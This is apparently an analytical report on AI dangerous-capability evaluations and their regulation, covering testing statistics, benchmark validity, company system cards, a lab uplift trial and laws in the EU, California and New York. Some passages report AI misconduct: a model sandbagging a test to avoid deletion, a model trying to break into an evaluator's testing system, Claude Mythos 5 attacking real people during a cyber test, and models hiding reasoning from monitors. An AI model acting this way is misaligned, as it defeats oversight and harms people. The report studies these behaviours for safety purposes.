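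Evaluators can use statistics to measure part of the uncertainty that remains when a model fails a test. Suppose a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 2.95%. The evaluators can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 3%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit.

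A rate below 3% is low for a single attempt, but it allows for as many as 295 successes in 10,000 attempts, which an attacker could automate. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 100 attempts are too few to show that. A model that succeeds on average once in every 10,000 attempts would score zero out of 100 about 99% of the time, yet someone who made 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

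| What the evaluators want to show, with 95% confidence | Consecutive failures they need |
|---|---|
| The success rate is below 3% | About 100 |
| The success rate is below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 10,000 attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing any success | About 584,000 |

Even these figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they often are not. If evaluators try ten tasks ten times each, and the model always solves or always fails a given task, the 100 attempts provide only as much information as ten. The upper bound then rises from 3% to about 26% of tasks of that kind. If a faulty tool spoils every attempt, none of the 100 provides any evidence of what the model can do.

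The bound also holds only for that task and that elicitation method. It accounts for chance variation between repeated attempts under the same conditions, but a better method changes the conditions. If GPT-4 Turbo's 5% had come from 100 attempts, the usual 95% interval would have run from about 2% to 11%. Even a correct calculation would have left the later result of 71% far outside that range. After elicitation improves, evaluators have to start counting attempts again from zero.

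Barnett and Thiergart say a fundamental limitation of testing is that it cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities. They make a partial exception for misuse, where evaluators only need to get more out of the model than attackers will. Evaluators may have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. This approach works only while the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) away from attackers, and it works better against amateurs than against states. For a model acting on its own, evaluators would have to be better than the model itself at using its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to show that they were.

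Evaluators also have to check how a model succeeded, since a high score may come from cheating. UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its own capability tests, but warned in July 2026 that the monitor probably missed some cases. In one cybersecurity test, a set-up mistake made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing system, which set off a security alert. Reaching the answer this way would not demonstrate the skill the task was meant to measure, though evaluators would still want to know about the behaviour.

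### What a score measures

Most research on the quality of AI tests concerns ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and 29 experts read the papers. The review examined construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, 53% came with any evidence of validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Where the creators defined what they were measuring, nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". The Oxford Internet Institute's press release on the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), compares the problem to inferring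 a doctor's expertise from a medical exam, which covers a small part of what doctors do.

The reviewers' judgements were imprecise, since two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Most of the benchmarks had nothing to do with catastrophic harm. The review describes the habits of the field that evaluators come from, and some evaluators do better. Bean and colleagues praised the clear definitions in work by Mary Phuong and colleagues, who test for dangerous capabilities at Google DeepMind.

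Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) suspected that many models score well on safety benchmarks because they are more capable in general, which would let a company present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. To check, they gathered the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They put the scores in a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread.

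They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. This combination, PC₁, accounted for about 71% of the variation. A model's capabilities score is its row of the table multiplied by those weights, (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

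| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as a proxy for human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of demographic groups | 33.2% |
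| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge relevant to cyberattacks | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. The figures for WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, are negative because they counted a wrong answer as safer. More capable models therefore scored as less safe, so a company could not use this test to pass off a more capable model as a safer one. Ren and colleagues judged it not prone to safety-washing, which is a point in favour of dangerous-capability tests over much of what else is called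 safety testing.

The same figures show another weakness. If a test of weapons knowledge ranks models in almost the same order as tests of school mathematics and common sense, it adds little to them. A company whose new model scores higher in biology may have learned only that the model knows more in general.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often ranked the models quite differently. A shared scoring format predicted how similar two benchmarks' rankings would be better than a shared subject did. Accuracy on a test called BBQ, one of the bias measures that companies report most often, tracked reasoning ability more closely than it tracked other measures of bias.

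Desai and colleagues caution that a weak correlation does not necessarily mean a test is bad, since safety has many parts. They also left out multi-turn tasks, including the hacking exercises and long autonomous tasks that companies rely on heavily. But a reader who sees that a model "passed a safety benchmark" should ask which one, because another with the same label might have ranked the model differently.

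### How companies got from scores to thresholds in 2025

To connect a test score with a threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known biological threat", a company has to say what score would indicate that the model had crossed the threshold, and why. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published system cards that mostly left this out.

OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its model o3. It described one as close to saturation, where strong models all score too high for the test to distinguish between them. On the others, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but did not explain how it knew that o3 could not yet do so, or what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind published scores from six multiple-choice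 tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison, and concluded that the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together, it gave Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not rule out dangerous biological abilities. It decided that Sonnet 4, which was less capable, did not need these protections. Anthropic published many scores for both models but mostly did not say which ones led to these decisions. With its previous model, it had written that one biology test was too saturated to rule out danger. It reported results from that test again in the new system card, without the warning.

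OpenAI also did not say what score on the cybersecurity tests would count as dangerous. Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, and OpenAI still concluded that its models fell short of a dangerous level.

Outsiders could see little of the companies' elicitation, and some of what they could see looked poor. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, when METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic answered that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, which may be true, but did not explain the difference. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability and later recalculated it to allow for several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72. The company deserves credit for the correction, which shows how much a score can depend on a choice few readers would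 notice.

Readers of these system cards could not check the inference from test results to safety, which is one of the five signs of a ritual. A company could publish the score that would cross its threshold, and explain why in a sentence, without revealing any test questions, so the need for secrecy about bioweapons does not explain the omission.

Anthropic's reporting has since become easier to challenge. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the case on misaligned behaviour into numbered claims and lists ways the assessment could be wrong. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Outsiders can dispute a claim like this, whereas a score alone gives them nothing to dispute.

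### A trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether the AI models of the time helped novices with laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), they recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had hardly any laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Before assigning the groups, they gave everyone four hours of training in using AI models.

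The participants then had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, working alone and without instruction. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

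| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Risk ratio 1.25, P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | Risk ratio 1.28, P = 0.025 |
| Typical task, estimated afterwards from all the data | – | – | Risk ratio 1.42, 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

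The models made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome, but the result is consistent with anything from their cutting the success rate by three quarters to their multiplying it by more than two and a half. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, which suggests a modest benefit.

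Hong and colleagues expected a bigger effect, as did the specialists and forecasters they surveyed, who on average predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Models of that period beat experts on written virology tests, but the novices often could not recognise a wrong answer or tell what to ask next. Of those with AI access, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The written tests had made the models look more useful to novices than they were, which shows that a poor proxy can also exaggerate a danger.

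The participants used o3, Gemini 2.5 and the Claude 4 models, whose system cards had explained so little. The trial gives some support to the companies' conclusion that strong scores did not yet mean a large increase in what novices could do. But the companies had released those models before the trial began, so they cannot have relied on it. They may have been right for reasons they did not publish, or by luck.

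It is less clear how far the trial's result applies to later models. Its upper limit of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 models used by beginners who had four hours of training and did not have to find materials or equip a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst case. The models often made mistakes in designing DNA that newer ones may not make, and people are getting better at using AI models.

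Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and companies now release new models faster than that. A trial like this can show whether written tests predict practical help, and others can repeat it with better models and more people, but it cannot show that a model built afterward is safe. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each funder had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. Registering the main outcome in advance left less room for anyone to bias the result.

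### Models that suspect a test

Testing also assumes that a model makes an effort and behaves as it would in ordinary use. Both assumptions may fail if the model recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It might deliberately score badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

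IAPS also reports that in UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the model before it. It disclosed that it thought it was being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, though it may have considered this without believing it. Alignment evaluations test how a model chooses to behave, so the figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 held back in tests of its biological knowledge.

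How worrying the 96% is depends on how often the model suspects it is being tested in real use, which the tests did not measure. If it suspects a test nearly everywhere, its suspicion does not distinguish tests from real work, and its behaviour in tests is still a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. But if it suspects a test in 96% of tests and only 5% of real tasks, it could act on the difference, and good behaviour in the tests would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

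Directly changing a model's awareness that it is being tested gives better evidence than counting how often it suspects a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. If so, tests of an aware model would understate how often it misbehaves. Hobbhahn runs Apollo, which sells expertise on this problem, but companies can repeat the experiment on their own models.

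Anthropic published little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic did use tools that examine a model's internal workings, and a judge model scored each transcript of its automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, the judge found that awareness of a test had shaped something the model did, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The 43% figure does not contradict UK AISI's 96%, because the two measure different things. The system card shows that awareness often affected the model's behaviour, but not whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

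Evaluators have often looked for test awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming less reliable. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed at most about six minutes' worth. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning may also recognise a test without writing that down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's post, found that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators will need access to models' internal workings to keep up.

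A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not excuse bad behaviour. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommended that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a suspected test is weaker evidence, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

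### The judgement on Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it had to take the last step, from evidence to a judgement of risk. It decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its biology thresholds, which concerns novel biological and chemical weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card by a writer who has examined many of them, quotes the main evidence. Anthropic had specialists work with the model for 16 hours on two harmless stand-in problems, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths, and graders then assessed their reports.

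Some results suggest a large increase in ability. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. Other results suggest the model was still far from dangerous. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model cited only superficially relevant research and overrated the novelty of small variations.

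Mowshowitz agreed with the decision, and it looks reasonable on these results. A plan that experts rate at 3 out of 10 for feasibility poses little threat, even if the model helped to write it quickly. But Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic had not made clear how high a number would have crossed the threshold, the same gap that the 2025 system cards had. One measure nearly doubled between models while another stayed low, and a reader cannot tell whether 30 working days or a feasibility score of 6 would have changed the decision.

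Mowshowitz's larger doubt was about a sudden jump in capability. Each new model does slightly better than the last, so each time the company can reasonably conclude that such a small improvement has not made the model dangerous. Mowshowitz expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." Barnett and Thiergart had made a similar, more general argument. Companies watch for precursors, which are lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones and so give some warning. But the gap between the two may be smaller than the companies expect, or both may appear together because the same advance produced them.

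Project Naptime showed how a jump in capability could happen without a new model. Anthropic attributed the model's weaknesses in the biology exercise partly to poor judgement, and a tool that filtered out its bad ideas might suddenly raise its feasibility scores. Anthropic's August risk report acknowledges, in its section on misalignment, that relevant abilities might also change suddenly with scale. A company that tests every model before release can still catch a jump it did not foresee, at least where the danger comes from users, but only if its evaluators draw out as much of the model's ability as an attacker would and the company has decided beforehand which score would stop the release.

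## How evaluations became something regulators accept

California regulates the developers of frontier models, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027, but neither state specifies a test score that should stop a release. Each requires developers to write their own rules and then holds them to those rules. The researchers who first proposed dangerous-capability evaluations as a basis for governance had asked for more than this.

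### From a research paper to a promise

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and twenty co-authors published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They listed nine kinds of ability to test for, including cyberattacks, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and autonomous replication, which they called self-proliferation. They proposed that a developer treat a model as highly dangerous if it had the abilities needed for extreme harm, assuming that someone would misuse it or that it would misbehave. Releasing such a model would require very strong controls and strong evidence of good behaviour. The developer would also consider a bad result when deciding whether to continue training the model and how closely to guard it.

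The co-authors worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center, universities and policy institutes. Jade Leung, one of the co-authors, later moved from OpenAI to UK AISI and became its chief technology officer. Company staff therefore helped design the scheme under which governments would test companies, much as Gieryn's work predicts. But the co-authors also warned that people might trust evaluations too much and release risky models as a result, which would be an odd warning to include if they aimed to reassure readers.

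Governments adopted testing more readily than they decided what should follow from a bad result. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, a group of governments and leading companies endorsed a statement that gave governments a role in testing models before and after release but did not cover what would happen to a model that did badly. President Biden's executive order that autumn required developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

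At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and promised to assess their models for severe risks, publish a safety framework, and set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below the thresholds. No later agreement among companies contains a plainer promise to act on a bad result. But the companies chose the thresholds and the tests themselves, and nobody could enforce the promise.

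### Four duties, and which of them bind

A rule about evaluations can require a company to test, report, let outsiders check, or act on a bad result. These duties are easy to confuse, but a rule could require a company to publish every score without requiring it to act on any of them.

The European Union comes closest to imposing all four. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the serious risks they find and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published that July, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but most large Western developers have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate their compliance in another way.

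Under the safety chapter, a company examines four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines tiers of risk in terms of measurable abilities, and it may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself. Before release, it sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model that includes its reasoning. It must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for evaluators and finds none. The public sees a summary at most. The AI Office can test the model itself, and the Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

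California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk, including the extent of any outside evaluators' involvement, though the law doesn't require it to use them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a threshold the day before releasing a model that would have crossed it, and publish the change and its justification three weeks later, without breaking this part of the law.

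New York's RAISE Act now resembles SB 53, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours, where California usually allows 15 days) and a new office in the state's financial regulator. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 was stronger, because it barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments removed the ban. California had earlier dropped a similar ban, along with a requirement for outside audits. Both were in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but not in SB 53, which he signed a year later.

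| Instrument | To test | To report | To let outsiders check | To act on a bad result | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | Promised, with governments taking part | Little detail | Government testers, by agreement | Nothing specific | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Promised; company picks the tests | Promised: a public framework | Company explains what part, if any, outsiders have | Promised: no deployment above the company's own threshold | Nobody |
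| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Binding; company picks most tests | Binding, mainly to the AI Office | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; AI Office may test | Binding duty to reduce risk; under the Code, release only if the company finds the risk acceptable | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Binding, as the company's framework describes | Binding, to the public and the state | Company must disclose whether outsiders took part | Only what the framework promises | State attorney general |
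| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Only what the framework promises | State attorney general |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Promised; company picks the tests | Promised, to the company's board | Promised: an auditor the company hires | Promised: fix problems found | Nobody |

Bargaining in both states removed the duty to act but left the duties to test and report. This is what Meyer and Rowan would expect, since a published assessment makes a company look responsible without committing it to anything expensive. Dropping the duty to act is also defensible, because a ban on "unreasonable" risk requires courts to decide what a test score means, and evaluators themselves cannot yet agree on that. Newsom also argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models might give the public a false sense of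 security, although the same objection applies to the weaker law that followed.

### An audit on one page

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the name Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) The accord is a page of text and a page of signatures, and it asks for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and see that the company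 fixes the problems they find.

The Accord's design resembles a bank's, with internal controls, internal audit, external audit and an audit committee. Power described how auditors came to examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself. The Accord's auditor likewise assesses whether the company's controls are working, not whether the model is dangerous.

The Accord creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". According to the Accord's text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law later.

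The Accord had no dates for two months, until December 3, when the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have its board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Under this schedule, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply, and it will write those standards itself.

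The federal government also examines some models less publicly. An executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to the AI policy database AGORA (*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). A voluntary framework supporting the order gives the government priority access to frontier systems through a confidential process. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the president in September to publish the framework. A secret government test could be a more serious check than the Accord, since the testers do not work for the company. But outsiders cannot tell what the tests measure or what happens to a model that fails them.

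### Standards, and tests that stand in for them

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, by two information scholars at the University of Michigan, argues that evaluations have acquired the authority of technical standards without going through the process that gives standards their authority (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026). An auditor has since been hired before the standards exist, which illustrates the argument.

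The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a standard as an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, developed by experts in the subject and usually approved by a recognised professional body. Most standards are voluntary, so their intended users have to accept them. The International Organization for Standardization seeks that acceptance through voting rules, balanced representation and procedures for dealing with objections. The Internet Engineering Task Force requires only "rough consensus".

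In most industries, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. A regulator can learn something from a crash test, for instance, because somebody has already decided how much force a passenger may suffer. Abdu and Jacobs say that in AI the evaluation comes first and then takes the place of the missing standard. New tests appear constantly, with little agreement on which to use for which purpose, so a company can choose the ones that suit it.

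They think that this comparison with standards offers a familiar way to govern a new technology and lends legitimacy to the people governing it. The danger comes when it lends legitimacy without helping anyone govern. If evaluations are as good as standards, whoever writes them must be as qualified as a standards body, and a company can present itself as an authority on biological weapons or child safety because it has built a test for them. Experts on the harms themselves lose influence to experts on AI. The US government put the word "standards" into CAISI's new name while making evaluations central to CAISI's work.

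Abdu and Jacobs cite, among other examples, Amodei's July 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, in which he compared AI with cars and aeroplanes but described the science of testing AI as "in its infancy". They read this as a case for delaying regulation and funding technical research. The testimony looks like the shifting self-description that Gieryn found among scientists, but Abdu and Jacobs read it too harshly. Amodei also recommended that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, and in the passage they quote, he asked for research so that a testing regime would be "actually effective".

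In their essay, Abdu and Jacobs analyse language and do not measure how often regulators defer to company tests. Many of their examples, such as GPT-4's result on the bar exam, come from ordinary benchmarks that no safety framework uses. The comparison also makes standards look better than they are. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that industry has often dominated standards bodies, that companies use standards as marketing, and that since about the 1980s small groups of firms have written standards among themselves to avoid slow consultation with everyone else.

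The EU's AI Act supports their argument, but the drafting of its Code of Practice weakens it. The Act requires companies to evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools", although no accepted protocols for dangerous capabilities existed when legislators wrote those words. The Code had to fill the gap. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, including academics, civil society groups and the companies, which also had their own workshops with the drafters. That is much closer to a standards process than anything behind SB 53 or the Accord. It produced agreement on which risks to examine and how to document them, but not on which tests to run or which scores are too high.

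Abdu and Jacobs think that relabelling evaluations as standards would only add to the tests' unearned authority. They want policymakers to set the standards with experts on each harm and the people it affects before choosing the tests. That order is right for biological weapons, where specialists could say in advance how much help to a novice would be too much. It is harder to follow for loss of control, where nobody has seen the harm and evaluators are still finding out what to look for.

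### Who has to prove what

People who fear the technology far more than Abdu and Jacobs do also object that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading AI scientists have warned that AI might cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely that is. Given that risk and uncertainty, the critics argue, a company should have to prove that its work is safe before it continues. Under evaluation, the company may instead carry on until somebody demonstrates that a particular model is dangerous, and that work falls to nonprofits and public bodies. Every evaluation that finds no danger then makes people a little less worried, although UK AISI itself says that its tests cannot designate a system as safe.

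The critics add that evaluations are useful only if a law forbids the release of dangerous models, and that the money and talent that went into testing would have been better spent campaigning for such a law.

Defenders reply that evaluators did not create this burden of proof. In most countries people may sell a new product unless a law forbids it, so the public would have to make the case for regulating AI even without evaluations, and evaluators have given it some of the evidence. Testing also makes a stricter law easier to pass and carry out. Legislators find it easier to require an existing test than one nobody knows how to run, and there are now organisations that could start work when such a law passes.

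The history of American drug regulation supports both sides. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people. Congress responded the next year by requiring manufacturers to test new drugs for safety and submit the results. A company could still start selling after a fixed period, normally 60 days, unless the government objected. Congress did not require positive approval and evidence that a drug worked until 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The 1938 testing system did help prepare for shifting the burden from the government to manufacturers, but the shift took 24 years and a second disaster. Critics of AI evaluation doubt that there will be as much time.

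The law determines who bears the burden of proof. The same biology evaluation could support a regime in which the government must prove danger or one in which the company must prove safety. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice assign the burden differently. Under SB 53, California's attorney general has to show that a company broke its own framework, while a company that follows the Code has to justify its release to the AI Office in advance.

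However, reversing the burden of proof would expose the weakness of the tests. Failing to elicit an ability does not prove that a model lacks it, so a regulator who demanded proof of safety would have to halt frontier development, as Barnett and Thiergart accepted. A regulator who did not want to stop the industry would have to accept weaker evidence, and would soon be licensing models based on tests that cannot justify the licence. The stricter law could then make evaluations more of a legitimating ritual, because government approval reassures people more than a company's own report does, regardless of the evidence behind it.

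### When a safety claim becomes evidence

Other people can use a company's published safety claims as evidence against it. In mid-October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A subpoena does not mean that the agency has found wrongdoing.

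The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies, though it has no special power over AI. It considers a claim deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If a company advertises that tests prove something, it must have tests that prove it. The agency used the same power to enforce the promises companies had made in privacy policies they published voluntarily.

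Some statements in a system card would fit that pattern. "Our classifiers block requests for help with nerve agents" is a factual claim that an investigator can check against the company's records. "We judge the overall risk to be low" is an opinion, which is harder to challenge unless the company had no basis for it or did not believe it. The FTC might also struggle to show that customers choose a chatbot because of its score on a virology test. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk whether or not a customer relied on them, though it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

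Companies also describe the risks of AI to investors. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies include such warnings partly because investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out. A company therefore has a legal incentive to tell investors about danger, even though it has a commercial incentive to tell customers about safety. Both accounts can be accurate, but reading only one gives a lopsided picture.

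Legal exposure gives published evaluations some of the force that the Accord lacks. But it also encourages companies to write less or to write vaguely, because the company that publishes the most detail has the most to defend. SB 53 guards against this by setting a minimum that every large developer must publish, while the FTC's power sets no minimum. Both punish false reports rather than dangerous models. A company that truthfully published an alarming result and released the model anyway would have little to fear from a law against deception, unless it had promised to do otherwise.

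### The power to say no

Congress has spent the second half of 2026 discussing whether to add the duty that the states left out, and its proposals have become stricter. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the draft became the FRONTIER Act, which called for independent audits, incident reports and model cards, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). AI agents then broke into outside systems in a series of incidents over the summer. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that by September, Senate negotiators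 were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws.

Two days after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate. The letter, published by ARI (2026), asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and the preservation of states' right to go further. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Common Cause, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They were a much broader group than the one that designed the tests in 2023, but they asked for more evaluation, not a different kind.

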